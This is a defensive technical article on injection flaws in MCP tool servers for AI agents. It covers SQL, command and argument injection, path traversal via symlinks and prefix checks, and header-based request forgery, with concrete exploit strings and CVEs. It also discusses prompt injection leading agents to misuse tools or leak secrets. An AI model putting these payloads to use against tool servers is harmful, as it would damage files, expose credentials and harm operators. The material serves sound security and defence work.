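Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, suggests starting with a search of the logs for characters such as `;`, because they are uncommon in typical MCP traffic. That is plausible for a tool that searches support tickets, but many agents end every SQL statement with a semicolon, so the same search on a `query` parameter would return most of the log. The guide also suggests flagging queries that differ from a tool's past queries. This works if the queries follow a fixed form, but it would flag many queries from an analyst's agent, which writes a new one for every question.

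The comment and `UNION` rules make most sense on data parameters, where an attacker controls one slot in a developer's query and uses `--` to remove what follows the slot or `UNION` to reach a table the query doesn't mention. An agent that writes the whole query doesn't need to remove anything and can name any table directly. A `UNION` rule on the `query` parameter therefore blocks ordinary reporting queries without limiting what an attacker can do.

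In a whole query, comments help an attacker only by disguising it. A database treats `/**/` as a space, so a pattern that expects a space between two keywords can fail to match them. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) disclosed that inline comments could get a statement past the read-only check in Amazon's MySQL server for agents. Version 1.0.23 of the server fixes the flaw. Blocking every comment, as AgentShield does, closes this gap but also rejects queries in which the model used comments to explain its work. Removing comments before matching rejects fewer of these queries, but the removal has to follow the rules of the database in use, because MySQL executes the text inside comments that begin with `/*!`.

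Always-true conditions are hard to list because there are endless ways to write one, such as `1=1`, `2 > 1` or any comparison of a column with itself. Legitimate queries also contain them. Programs that assemble queries often start with `WHERE 1=1` so that every later condition can begin with `AND`, and language models now write queries this way too. AEGIS's false alarms on `OR` came from an attempt to catch attacks that use always-true conditions.

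Of the five rules, a time-delay rule probably blocks the fewest legitimate queries on a code parameter, since agents rarely need to make a database wait. It should match the function call rather than the bare word, or it will also block a health app's queries that use a column named `sleep`. A very large join can cause a similar delay without calling such a function. Setting a maximum query time in the database limits both kinds of delay.

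AgentShield's two remaining SQL rules block destructive statements and administrative commands. One pattern matches `DELETE FROM` and a table name at the very end of the text, to catch a deletion without a `WHERE` clause. It needs to allow an optional semicolon before the end, or it will miss statements that finish with one. Another pattern matches `GRANT` as a separate word. If it ignores letter case, it will also block `find_customer` calls that look up anyone named Grant.

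None of these types covers a function with side effects, such as the one in Tal's demonstration. A blocklist could add `pg_terminate_backend`, but databases ship with hundreds of functions and users can define their own.

### What makes an input an injection

In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Zhendong Su and Gary Wassermann defined an injection as an input that does not stay within one syntactic unit of the finished query, instead of listing suspicious text. A syntactic unit is a complete piece of the grammar, such as a number, a quoted string or a whole condition. A parser finds these units by breaking the query into a tree.

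Suppose a developer writes `WHERE id = ` and the tool pastes in the argument `1 OR 1=1`. The condition has this tree:

```text
            OR
          /    \
     id = 1    1=1
```

The `1` on the left, the `OR`, and the comparison on the right all came from the argument. The smallest branch containing all three is the whole condition, which also contains the developer's `id =`. No branch consists of only the argument, so the argument is an injection.

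Now suppose another tool searches notes and puts the same argument between quotation marks, as in `WHERE note = '1 OR 1=1'`. The eight characters are now a single string, and the query looks for notes with exactly this text. A pattern that checks only the argument gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them, however carefully someone writes it. Telling the cases apart requires the rest of the query, which exists only after the tool's code has assembled it.

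Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCheck, works at that point. It places special brackets around each input, carries them into the finished query, and parses that query with a grammar that accepts brackets only around complete units of permitted kinds. If the parse fails, SQLCheck blocks the query. Su and Wassermann reported no missed attacks and no false alarms on the web applications they tested. A tool server could run the same check, but a gateway that receives only the arguments could not.

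The definition can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose a tool restricts each client to its own rows by putting `WHERE tenant = 5 AND ` before a `filter` argument, and an agent writes `active = 1 OR vip = 1` as the filter. SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the query returns the active rows of tenant 5 and the VIP rows of every tenant. The definition flags the argument because it spans two branches. If the tool puts parentheses around the argument, the same filter becomes a single condition and does what the agent meant.

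The definition is not useful for `read_query`. The argument is the whole query, so it matches the root of the parse tree, and any query that parses satisfies the definition. `DROP TABLE customers` and `SELECT 1` both pass. Consistent with this, NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025) lists GitHub's classification of the PostgreSQL flaw as improper access control. A developer could restrict the permitted unit to a single `SELECT` statement, which would exclude a second statement but still allow the `SELECT` that ends another session, because it is grammatically valid.

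### Detectors that split the text into tokens

libinjection, a small library that Nick Galbreath released in 2012, stands between patterns and a full parser. It splits an argument into tokens, the words and symbols of SQL, and replaces each with a letter or sign for its type. The result is a short fingerprint of at most five characters, which libinjection looks up in a list compiled from known attacks.

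The detector doesn't have the finished query, so it reads the argument as if it began outside quotation marks, then inside single ones, then inside double ones. Read as if inside single quotation marks, `x' OR '1'='1` becomes a string, a logical operator, a string, a comparison and a string, which gives the fingerprint `s&sos`. Changing the attack's values, spacing or letter case doesn't change the fingerprint, so one entry replaces many patterns. Read the same way, `O'Brien` becomes a string followed by an ordinary word, a sequence that doesn't continue as SQL.

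libinjection is limited because it has to guess where the tool will place the input. It gives `1 OR 1=1` the same verdict whether the text will go after `id =` or inside a quoted note, so the proof about patterns applies to it as well. It can also miss an attack whose fingerprint nobody has added, and databases differ in what they accept as a token. These faults are tolerable in a second line of defence on a data parameter, but libinjection is of little use on `query`, for the same reason as keyword rules.

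### Bound values for data

For data parameters, the remedy is to keep the value out of the query text altogether. With bound parameters, the tool's code puts a placeholder in the query and sends the value separately:

```js
connection.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", ["O'Brien"]);
```

The database parses the query before it receives the value, so it always treats the value as one unit. A search for O'Brien returns O'Brien's record, and a search for `x' OR '1'='1` returns nothing because no customer has that name. This guarantees the property that SQLCheck tests for.

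A placeholder can stand only for a value, though, not for a table or column name. VulDB's *Submit #836490* (2026) describes another MySQL server for agents. Its code took a table name from an address supplied by the caller and inserted it directly after `SELECT * FROM`. OSV's *CVE-2026-11529* lists version 0.3.0 as the fix. An allowlist works well for table names because the database can supply the complete list of them. The flaw was in the code for MCP resources, which are items that a client reads by address, so a detector that inspects only tool calls would have missed the attack.

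Binding also says nothing about permission. If the agent asks for customer 4711 on behalf of customer 4712, the query is perfectly well formed.

### Parsers, driver settings and roles for whole queries

When the argument is a complete query, a defender needs several measures together. Sawicki recommends replacing word lists with a parser and authorising every statement the parser finds. A parser counts statements correctly, ignores semicolons inside strings and can list the tables and functions in the query. The tool can then accept one `SELECT` that uses approved tables and a few dozen approved functions, such as `count` and `lower`. This would have stopped Tal's third query.

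The parser must interpret SQL the same way the database does, or the database will run something other than what the tool approved. A parser that doesn't support the database's newer syntax will also reject harmless queries. `mcp-server-mysql`, a different project that getcommit.dev reviewed by hand, combines a parser with read-only transactions, in which the database itself blocks writes. The reviewers found a way around the parser's permission check, but it works only if the operator turns off those transactions.

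The driver setting is the easiest to fix. Budibase, a platform for building business applications, had enabled `multipleStatements`, as `mcp-database-server` does, and fixed it by changing `true` to `false`. If the code still pastes a value into the query, an attacker can still add an `OR` or `UNION`, which needs no second statement. In that case, SecureLayer7's *Budibase MySQL Integration SQL Injection via multipleStatements* overstates the fix when it concludes that the change neutralises the injection entirely. Disabling the setting does protect a read-only transaction, which a second statement could otherwise end before writing. PostgreSQL similarly accepts only one command in a prepared statement.

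A read-only role is the measure that depends least on reading the query correctly. In PostgreSQL it takes two lines:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO agent_reader;
```

If the agent connects with this role, the database blocks any statement that would drop or change those tables, however it is written and wherever it appears in the query. AWS calls its own server's read-only mode a best-effort safeguard and the database user's permissions the effective boundary. It also advises against giving that user the `FILE` privilege, which lets MySQL read and write files on its host.

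Even this role would not have prevented Tal's demonstration in every setup. PostgreSQL lets a role end its own sessions, so if all users of an agent share `agent_reader`, one user's query can stop another's. An administrator can revoke the right to call `pg_terminate_backend` or give each user a separate role. User-defined functions also need review, because some run with their owner's rights and can write data even when the caller has read-only access.

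The role also doesn't keep data private, because a prompt injection can still lead the agent to read the whole `customers` table and put it in a reply. Separate roles help here too if the administrator adds row-level rules that limit results to rows belonging to the person the agent is working for.

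## Command injection: the Git server and arguments that become options

`mcp-server-git` is Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, the program that developers use to track changes to their code. One of its tools, `git_diff`, shows how the files in a project differ from another version. The parameter `target` names that version, usually as a branch such as `main`. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, written by the security company that found a flaw in this tool, reproduces the line that did the work until December 2025:

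```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

If `target` is `main`, this line runs `git diff --unified=3 main`. Git treats arguments that start with a hyphen, such as `--unified=3`, as options, which are settings that change what a program does. If `target` is `--output=/path/to/file`, Git therefore treats it as an option too and writes the comparison to that file. The comparison is usually empty, so an attacker could use the tool to wipe any file the server has permission to change.

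Cyata reported the flaw, CVE-2025-68144, in July 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in December. TechRadar's news story about the fix, *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, mentions no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Two accounts of one flaw

He and colleagues list this flaw among their seven command injections and attribute it to "unsanitized shell execution". Their example argument has `--output=` followed by a semicolon and a `curl` command that would send the password file to an attacker. Cyata classifies the flaw as argument injection, and its example has no semicolon. A defender who relied on the first account might write a rule that blocks semicolons, which would stop that account's example but miss the real attack.

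In its official record of the flaw, the CVE Program (2025) supports Cyata and explains that Git would treat values that look like options as options. It rates the flaw 6.3 out of 10, or medium, while He and colleagues list it as "Critical". The score reflects serious damage to files but no loss of confidential data, which would be odd for a flaw that could send out the password file.

The code supports the same conclusion. `repo.git.diff` belongs to the GitPython library, which by default starts Git directly with a list of separate arguments and no shell. The library has a setting that adds a shell, which GitPython warns against, and the code Cyata published doesn't turn it on. Without a shell, the semicolon and the `curl` command in He and colleagues' example are treated as part of a file name, which Git would probably fail to open.

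The fix is the best evidence. Glama's *git_diff* shows the current source, which is slightly shortened here:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName("cannot start with '-'")
repo.rev_parse(target)
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The first check rejects a value that starts with a hyphen. The second, `rev_parse`, raises an error unless the value names something that exists in the repository. The last line, which runs Git, is unchanged. If that line used a shell, the fix would be inadequate, because Git allows semicolons and pipes in branch names, so a hostile branch name could pass both checks.

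Cyata's title may have added to the confusion. The code execution it refers to came from combining a different flaw in the server with a second tool that could write files. That attack involves a shell, because Git uses one to run certain commands from a repository's settings, but it does not involve `git_diff`.

The sources also differ on which version is safe. The CVE record gives 2025.12.17, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) gives 2025.12.18. The OSV entry lists 2025.11.25 as the last affected release, so 2025.12.17 was probably never published.

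### Shell injection needs a shell, argument injection doesn't

`mcp-package-docs`, an MCP server that looks up documentation for software packages, had a true shell injection vulnerability. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025), the server put its callers' input into a command string and passed it to `child_process.exec`, which runs the whole string in a shell. A shell treats some characters, known as metacharacters, as instructions. The semicolon in the host lookup attack, `example.com; cat /etc/passwd`, is one of them. `&&` runs a second command if the first succeeds, and a pipe (`|`) feeds the output of one program into another. `$(...)` runs the command inside the parentheses and is replaced by its output. Any of these in a package name could start a program the developer didn't intend to run.

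The finder's advisory (in a copy hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre) recommends replacing `exec` with `execFile`. `execFile` takes the program's name and a list of arguments and runs the program without a shell, so a semicolon in a package name can't start a new command.

Argument injection is still possible after that change. Each value reaches the program intact, but the program can still interpret it as an option. The attacker can't add a second command but can change what the first one does. The potential harm depends on the program. Git has options that write files and others that specify a program to run, while a simple calculator may have no options worth abusing.

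MITRE's *CWE-88* is the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. University of Bamberg's fuller version of *CWE-88* warns that programmers who have dealt with shell metacharacters may be even more confident that a program will process only the options they wrote. GCVE's *CWE-88* suggests passing arguments separately instead of building one string, which stops a value such as `main --output=file` from splitting at the space into two arguments. This wouldn't have helped the Git server, which already passed its arguments separately.

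The caller controlled the first character of `target` because the code passed it as a separate argument. The other value in the vulnerable line, `context_lines`, was never exposed in this way because the code attaches it to `--unified=`, so the argument Git receives always begins with that prefix.

### Three common rules on both attacks

One kind of rule searches for semicolons, double ampersands and pipes, as Mooney suggests. A second looks for program names, as MCP-Guard does with its list of six. A third rejects any value that starts with a hyphen. The table shows how each rule handles the host lookup attack and the Git server's flaw.

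| Rule | `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` | `--output=/path/to/file` | Harmless input that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon, `&&` or pipe | caught | missed | `cd web && npm test` |
| `sh`, `bash`, `curl`, `rm`, `wget` or `chmod` as a word | missed | missed | `chmod +x build.sh` |
| Hyphen at the start | missed | caught | `-`, Git's shorthand for the previous branch |

Coding agents often use metacharacters in ordinary work. `git log --oneline | head -20` shows the last 20 commits, and a one-line loop over image files needs at least two semicolons. The rule also matches `grep -E "error|warning" app.log`, even though the pipe is inside quotation marks and means "or", so the shell never acts on it. The rule flags the commit message "Fix login; add test" too, although it is plain data.

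It can also miss shell injection. The published test for `mcp-package-docs` used `$(...)` and contained none of Mooney's three symbols. A defender can add `$(` and the backtick, an older form of the same syntax, but programmers often put backticks around function names in commit messages, so the backtick would also flag harmless text.

Rules that match a list of program names do worse. MCP-Guard's pattern treats a dot as the edge of a word, so `sh` matches in `build.sh` and the rule flags every call that names a shell script. It would also flag a `git_diff` call on a branch named `fix/curl-timeout`. An attacker can avoid a match by using any of the hundreds of programs that aren't on the list.

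The hyphen rule works well on `target` because Git also uses the first character to decide whether an argument is an option, so the rule catches every value that Git could parse as one. Git doesn't allow branch names that start with a hyphen, so the rule blocks almost no real branches. An agent that sends `-` to `git_checkout` to return to its previous branch will get an error and has to give the branch's name instead. The `rev_parse` check, the other half of the fix, probably blocks more legitimate input. It looks for a single object, so it is likely to reject `main..feature`, a range that `git diff` accepts.

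A gateway can apply the hyphen rule without access to the repository, which is useful when a server has no fix. OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026), from September 2026, reports that an unrelated Git server lacks the check on parameters including `ref`. OSV marks releases up to 2.15.3 as affected and lists no fixed version. A policy in JSON Schema could cover the gap:

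```json
"ref": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[^-]" }
```

The first `^` marks the start of the value, and `[^-]` accepts any character except a hyphen. The policy should name the parameters it covers, because elsewhere a leading hyphen is often harmless. For example, an agent that searches source code for uses of `--verbose` has to send exactly that text. Some commit messages are lists that begin with a hyphen, and these are safe if the tool passes them after Git's `-m` option, which takes the next argument as the message whatever it starts with. The rule is useless on a parameter that holds a whole command, because the first character belongs to the program's name and nearly every command has options after it.

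git.hoyer.xyz's *fix(security): expand git argument sanitization (#523)*, a change to an agent's Git tool, combines the approaches. It blocks semicolons, pipes and several other metacharacters, as well as a list of options that includes `--pager=`, `--editor=` and `-c`, which overrides Git's settings. The filter matches only an exact `-c` or a value starting with `-c=`, because a search for `-c` anywhere would also match `--cached`, a routine option for comparing changes that are ready to commit. To catch such false alarms, the developers added a test that checks that `--cached` and ordinary values such as `main` and `src/main.rs` still pass. The filter also blocks `--no-verify`, which skips a project's own checks before a commit. This rule limits what the agent may do and would make sense even if injection were impossible.

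### The shell rewrites a command before running it

For a tool that accepts whole shell commands, better patterns only help so much. Before Bash, a widely used shell, runs a command, it replaces variables with their values, runs anything inside `$(...)`, turns wildcards into lists of file names and removes quotation marks. A filter reads the text before any of this happens. Consider a line from an ordinary build script:

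```bash
rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*
```

If the variable `BUILD_DIR` holds `/home/ana/app/build`, the command empties the build folder. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and deletes everything on the machine that the user is allowed to delete. As with `1 OR 1=1` in SQL, a rule that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

Wildcards can also produce an argument injection. In a folder that contains a file named `-r`, the command `rm *` becomes `rm -r` followed by the names of the other files and folders. `rm` treats the file's name as an option and deletes the folders and their contents, although the original command had no hyphen. Quotation marks can split a program's name in the text that the filter searches, and the shell then removes them. Encoded commands hide the name completely.

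A filter could try to carry out the same steps, but it would need the variables, the folder's contents and the shell's settings as they will be when the command runs. To find out what `$(...)` produces, it would have to run the command it was supposed to check. GitPython's developers discouraged the use of a shell partly because it isn't usually feasible to account for the effects of shell expansion. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular open-source coding and computer-use agents in 2026 and found 10 vulnerable to commands that Bash turns into something more harmful than their text suggests.

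### Remedies for tools with a fixed job

A tool such as `git_diff` always runs the same program, and its caller supplies only a value or two. The tool doesn't need pipes or wildcards, so a coding agent loses nothing if the tool passes its arguments as a list without a shell. This prevents shell injection but not argument injection.

One way to do that is an end-of-options marker, which makes a program treat everything after it as plain values. Most command-line programs use `--`. Many Git commands use `--` to separate versions from file names, so in 2019 Git added a different marker, `--end-of-options`. The developer has to know which marker each program accepts and where it goes. Older versions of Git don't support `--end-of-options`, and `git checkout` rejected it until early 2024, so a server that relied on it would fail for some users. Anthropic's fix instead refuses values that start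 with a hyphen. This works with every version of Git but, unlike the marker, blocks legitimate values that start with one.

A library that reads the repository itself prevents this problem, since there is no command line on which a value could become an option. He and colleagues recommend library calls in their account of the flaw. But the vulnerable server was already using a library, GitPython, which runs the `git` program for many of its functions. In August 2026 GCVE listed a GitPython advisory about options that the library passed to Git unchecked, which let an attacker overwrite files. GitHub later withdrew that entry as a duplicate. Libraries such as libgit2 and Dulwich do much of Git's work themselves, but they don't support everything Git does, so an agent may lose some functions. Their users also depend on the library's developers to repeat Git's security fixes. Test runners and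 compilers usually have no equivalent library.

### Remedies for a shell tool

Most coding agents also have a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. An operator can take away the shell and accept only a program and a list of arguments, such as `["npm", "test"]`. The agent then loses pipes, loops, wildcards and the ability to save output to a file. It can often work around this, for example by asking Git for 20 entries instead of trimming a longer list with `head`. But a test run may print thousands of lines, and without a pipe to `tail` they all go back to the model unless the tool shortens them. Tasks that took one command may also take several calls, with a wait for the model each time.

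An allowlist of programs also has to specify which options each program may use. The `--output` option made `git diff` overwrite files, although the command seems only to read and Anthropic's server labels the tool read-only. A list could allow `git diff` only with `--stat`, `--name-only` and `--cached`. The agent would then be interrupted whenever it needed an unlisted option, such as `--word-diff` to review a change in a text document.

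An operator who allows a coding agent to edit code and run the tests has in effect allowed it to run any program, even if the allowlist has only one entry. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` specifies, and the agent can edit that file. Build tools such as `make` work similarly.

Parsing the command removes many of the false alarms. A parser for the shell's grammar can recognize the pipe in `"error|warning"` as ordinary text, and it can split `cd web && npm test` into two commands and check each against the allowlist. It can't determine what a variable will contain or what `$(...)` will return. The safe response is to hold such commands for a person to review, but agents write them all the time, for example `git checkout -b fix-$(date +%F)` to put today's date in a branch name. The operator can approve a few common forms in advance, but then has more rules to maintain.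 As with SQL, the parser also has to match the interpreter in use, because Bash and PowerShell have different syntax.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever command started it. These limits don't depend on reading the command correctly, so neither expansion nor an edited `package.json` gets around them. If the sandbox exposes only the project folder, `rm -rf /*` can delete the project but not the user's other documents. The user can restore the project from a copy stored elsewhere.

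A sandbox hinders work that needs resources outside it. Installing a package requires network access, publishing code requires a password or key, and some tests need a database that runs on the developer's own machine. Each exception to the sandbox's restrictions lets a hostile command reach more. An operator can limit the exceptions by letting the sandbox contact only the package registry and keeping the publishing key outside the sandbox. The agent can then run its tests and shell scripts without interruption, and a person approves each publication.

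## Path traversal: checking the resolved path instead of the text

Starting `mcp-server-git` with `--repository /srv/app` should limit the agent to the repository in that folder. Until December 2025, the server opened any repository that a tool call specified in its `repo_path` parameter. Cyata found that the code never compared this path with the configured one. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) confirms the flaw as CVE-2025-68145 and rates it 6.4 out of 10.

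The server's `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, had no path check either. An attacker could use it to turn a folder such as `/home/user/.ssh`, which holds login keys, into a repository and then read the contents with the other Git tools. Anthropic classed Cyata's first report as informative in June 2025. It reopened the case a month later, after Cyata had also reported the `git_diff` flaw and a way to run code.

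CVE-2025-68145 arose because the path wasn't checked at all, so an ordinary absolute path such as `/home/ana/other-repo` worked as well as one containing `../`. He and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to an incomplete check and give `../another-repo/.git` as the hostile argument. A rule based on their example would match `../` but miss the absolute path.

The fix resolves both the requested path and the configured path, following any links, and rejects the call unless the requested path is inside the configured one. It came in the same release as the `git_diff` fix.

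The new check covered `repo_path` but not the file names that callers pass to `git_add`. GitLab describes how names containing `../` could still add files from outside the repository to a commit, which the agent might then publish. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by passing the names to the `git` program, which rejects files outside the repository. The server had previously used a library function that lacked this check.

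### Two flaws in the filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server lets an agent read, write and list files in folders that the operator chooses. Unlike the Git server, it did check paths. Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, describes two ways past the check, which he found in March 2025 while working for the security company Cymulate. The first exploits this comparison:

```js
allowedDirectories.some(dir => normalizedRequested.startsWith(dir))
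```

If the operator permits `/srv/app`, the code accepts any path that begins with those eight characters. That includes `/srv/app/readme.md`, but also `/srv/app-private/keys.txt`, which is in a neighbouring folder. Developers often add endings such as `-old` or `-backup` to folder names, so an attacker may find a suitable neighbour already there. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) confirms the flaw, CVE-2025-53110, and rates its severity 7.3.

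The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involves symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another path. A program that opens a link normally gets the file it points to. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the permitted folders. But the same block of code also handled errors for files that didn't exist yet. A new file can't be looked up, so the code checked its parent folder instead. It did the same after an error about a forbidden link. The folder containing the link was permitted, so the server approved the path.

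OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) confirms this flaw as well, with the same severity. Version 2025.7.1 fixes both.

Beber used a link to read `/etc/sudoers`, which lists who may run commands as administrator. He also wrote a file that macOS runs at the next login. Claude, the model in his test, later compared the folder it had opened with the permitted list and flagged a possible security vulnerability, but the server had already granted access.

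In Beber's test, the attacker had an account on the same machine and used it to create the link. A link can also arrive in an archive or a cloned repository, without the attacker logging in.

The fallback should run only on errors that mean "file not found". This isn't enough when the tool writes files, because a link to a file that doesn't exist yet can produce the same error. The tool should also create new files in exclusive mode, which fails if anything already has the name, even a broken link.

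### What a match on `../` gets wrong

A rule that matches `../` would have caught the attack on `git_add`, but it would have missed every path and link attack that Cyata and Beber demonstrated. Cyata used absolute paths, and Beber's paths named a neighbouring folder and a link. The rule also misses encoded dots and slashes unless something decodes them first, but these attacks needed no encoding.

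In a code repository the rule also causes many false alarms. JavaScript and TypeScript files often load code from the folder above with a relative import:

```js
import { formatPrice } from "../lib/prices";
```

When an agent writes a file that contains `../`, the file's whole text is an argument to the writing tool. AEGIS searches every string in a call and has a pattern for `../`, so it would flag the call. An editing tool that takes the old and new text as separate arguments could trigger the pattern twice if both contain `../`.

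Restricting the rule to path parameters removes these alarms, since no interpreter opens the imported path during the write. The restricted rule still flags relative paths that stay inside the project. For example, an agent working in `src/pages` may send `../components/menu.ts`, a file it is allowed to edit.

### The containment test

A tool server can find out where a path leads and compare that location with the permitted folder:

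```text
root   = resolve("/srv/app")             # remove dots, follow links
target = resolve(join(root, argument))

if components(target) begin with components(root):
    open(target)
else:
    refuse
```

The components of a path are the names between its slashes. `/srv/app` has the components `srv` and `app`, while `/srv/app-private/keys.txt` has `srv`, `app-private` and `keys.txt`. The second component differs, so the test refuses the path. With `/srv/app` as the permitted folder, the three tests give these results:

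| Path | Match on `../` | Text prefix | Resolved components |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/app/src/../README.md`, harmless | refuses | allows | allows |
| `/etc/passwd` | allows | refuses | refuses |
| `/srv/app-private/keys.txt` | allows | allows | refuses |
| `/srv/app/notes`, a link to `/etc/sudoers` | allows | allows | refuses |

Some developers keep the text comparison but require paths to begin with `/srv/app/`, including the trailing slash. This excludes the neighbouring folder, but it also rejects `/srv/app` itself, which an agent needs when it lists the project's files. If the permitted folder is `/`, adding a slash produces `//` and the test rejects every path. Comparing path components avoids both errors.

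The server has to resolve the permitted folder as well as the argument. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If the operator permits `/tmp/work` and the server resolves only the argument, every file in the folder appears to be outside it.

Removing `..` as text can also produce the wrong path when a symbolic link is involved. Suppose `/srv/app/shared` links to `/mnt/team/shared`. A program that removes `..` as text turns `/srv/app/shared/../keys` into `/srv/app/keys`, but a Unix system follows the link first and opens `/mnt/team/keys`. If the tool opens `target` rather than the original argument, it uses the path it tested.

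Relative paths need a fixed starting point. Beber's published code resolves them from the server process's working directory, not from the permitted folder. If a desktop application launches the server in `C:\Windows\system32`, a call for `reports/march.txt` fails even though the file is in the permitted folder. Joining the argument to the permitted folder's path, as in the pseudocode, prevents this.

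The test also blocks some legitimate work. Developers sometimes link a large data folder on another disk into a project, or use `npm link` to try out a package they are editing elsewhere. In both cases, the resolved path is outside the root. The operator can add the target as another permitted folder, which is safer than turning off link resolution.

A gateway usually can't run the full test because it can't inspect the server's links. It can still remove dots and compare components as text. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article on the Go blog, describes a similar function, `filepath.IsLocal`, which rejects absolute paths and relative paths that lead outside their starting folder. Neil considers such checks sufficient when attackers have no access to the local file system. But a gateway that used the function unchanged would block every call with an absolute path, including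 `/srv/app/readme.md`.

### Between the check and the opening

After the test approves `/srv/app/report.txt`, the operating system looks up every component of the path again when the tool opens it. If another program replaces `report.txt` with a link in between, the tool opens the link's target. Neil also describes an attack that moves a folder while the system is looking up a path, so that a later `..` leads somewhere else.

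The danger is limited because someone has to change the files at the right moment, and an attacker's program with the same rights as the tool server could open the target directly. The gap matters more when an agent's shell commands run in a sandbox but its file server runs outside, and both use the same project folder. A hostile build script could then swap in a link and get the file server to read a file that the sandbox blocks the script from reading.

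A directory handle narrows the gap. It is a reference to an open folder that stays attached to the folder even if someone renames it. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* describes how a program opens the root, then opens each further component relative to the handle it already has, refusing links along the way. The program then reads or writes through the last handle without looking up the path again.

By default, a file opened relative to a folder's handle can still be outside that folder. Go's developers point out that the usual Unix call, `openat`, accepts absolute paths and links that lead out. Linux's newer call, `openat2`, has a `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option that, according to Ubuntu's manual, makes the lookup fail if any component of the path is outside the starting folder. The option also rejects absolute paths and absolute links even when they lead back inside, so a tool that accepts full paths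 must first convert them to relative ones.

Go's `os.Root`, added in 2025, implements this method. It allows `a/../b` and relative links that stay within the root folder, so it blocks fewer harmless calls than a ban on dots or links. It doesn't stop someone with administrator rights from mounting an outside folder inside the root. `os.Root` has also had a flaw, CVE-2026-39822. According to the change to Go's *os* package that fixed it, a slash at the end of a path could make the system follow a link that the code relied on the system to refuse.

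Directory handles are harder to use in some tool servers. Anthropic's filesystem server runs on Node.js, and Neil notes that Node's file functions don't include `openat`, so a developer would need to add a component written in another language. For Python servers, Model Context Protocol's *path_security* offers `safe_join`, which resolves a path and raises an error if it escapes the root. The recommended code then opens the returned path by name, so the gap between checking and opening remains. In both cases, running the server under an account that can't read anything else sensitive limits the damage.

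### Lists of sensitive files

A containment test protects nothing inside the permitted folder. A user who wants help with several projects may permit the whole home folder, which usually contains `.ssh`. A list of sensitive names can then protect the keys while leaving the rest of the folder accessible. If the root is `/srv/app`, the containment test already rejects the user's `.ssh` folder and `/etc/passwd`, so the list adds little at the tool server. The list can still help at a gateway in front of a faulty server. A rule for `.ssh` would have matched the folder name in Cyata's `git_init` example.

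`.env` files are different because they usually sit in the project folder, so even a narrow root often contains one. Developers use them for settings that include passwords and API keys. Once an agent reads the file, a prompt injection could cause the model to put those secrets in a later tool call.

The list of sensitive files should be checked against the resolved path, since a symbolic link named `notes` can lead to a private key. It should also match whole names. A search for `.env` anywhere in a call would flag `process.env.PORT`, which is how JavaScript programs normally read a setting, and `.env.example`, a template that developers share because it contains no real secrets. With whole-name matching, the list needs separate entries for variants such as `.env.local`.

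A rule that matches `/etc/passwd` is more useful as an alert than as protection. On a modern Unix system, the file normally contains account names but no passwords, and every user can read it. Attackers and testers often request it to show that they can read files outside the permitted folder. An agent working on file permissions in a container may also read it to find which user has a particular user ID.

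Developers sometimes need the other files too. A developer might ask an agent to find out why a connection fails, which requires reading `.ssh/config`, or to copy a public key from the same folder. Neither task requires the private key. A rule can block private keys, allow public ones and send requests for `config` to a person. For `.env`, a tool could show the names of the settings and hide their values. The agent could then find a missing setting but not a typo in a database address.

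For writing, the list needs other entries, because some files contain no secrets but control which programs run. These include `.bashrc`, which Bash runs when it starts an interactive session, the macOS login files that Beber used, and `.git/config`, which Cyata used to run code through Git. An agent rarely needs to edit `.git/config` directly, because commands such as `git remote add` make the usual changes. A list enforced only by the file tool won't stop a shell command from writing to a listed file, so an agent with a shell also needs the restriction in its sandbox.

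## Server-side request forgery: the Atlassian server and addresses a tool should not fetch

`mcp-atlassian` is an unofficial, open-source MCP server that gives agents access to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, which many companies use to track work and write internal documentation. Pluto Security, the company that found the server's flaws, counted over four million downloads. Before version 0.17.0, released in February 2026, anyone who could reach the server over a network could choose where it sent its requests.

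### A destination outside the tool call

One copy of the server can work for several teams with different Jira sites, so it lets each client name its site in an HTTP header. The flaw, CVE-2026-27826, has a severity score of 8.2. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2621* (2026) includes a test whose core looks like this:

```text
X-Atlassian-Jira-Url: http://attacker.example:8888
X-Atlassian-Jira-Personal-Token: any-value

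{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "jira_get_issue",
              "arguments": { "issue_key": "PROJ-1" } } }
```

The server took the address from the first header and sent a request there without checking it against the Jira site the operator had configured. It accepted any text as the token and didn't require a login. The attack worked only if the server ran in HTTP mode, in which it listened on all of the machine's network interfaces by default.

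The only argument in this call is `PROJ-1`, an ordinary issue number, so a rule that inspects arguments has nothing to match. A gateway that also reads headers can stop the attack by accepting only the company's own sites in the two address headers (one is for Confluence). Deleting both headers from every incoming request would also stop it, but would break the server for teams that rely on them.

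More often, the URL is an argument in the tool call. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes a flaw in `mcp-markdownify-server`, which converts web pages to text. A crafted prompt could lead the model to call the server's `webpage-to-markdown` tool with a URL the attacker chose. A detection rule can inspect the URL parameter in that call.

### What the server can reach

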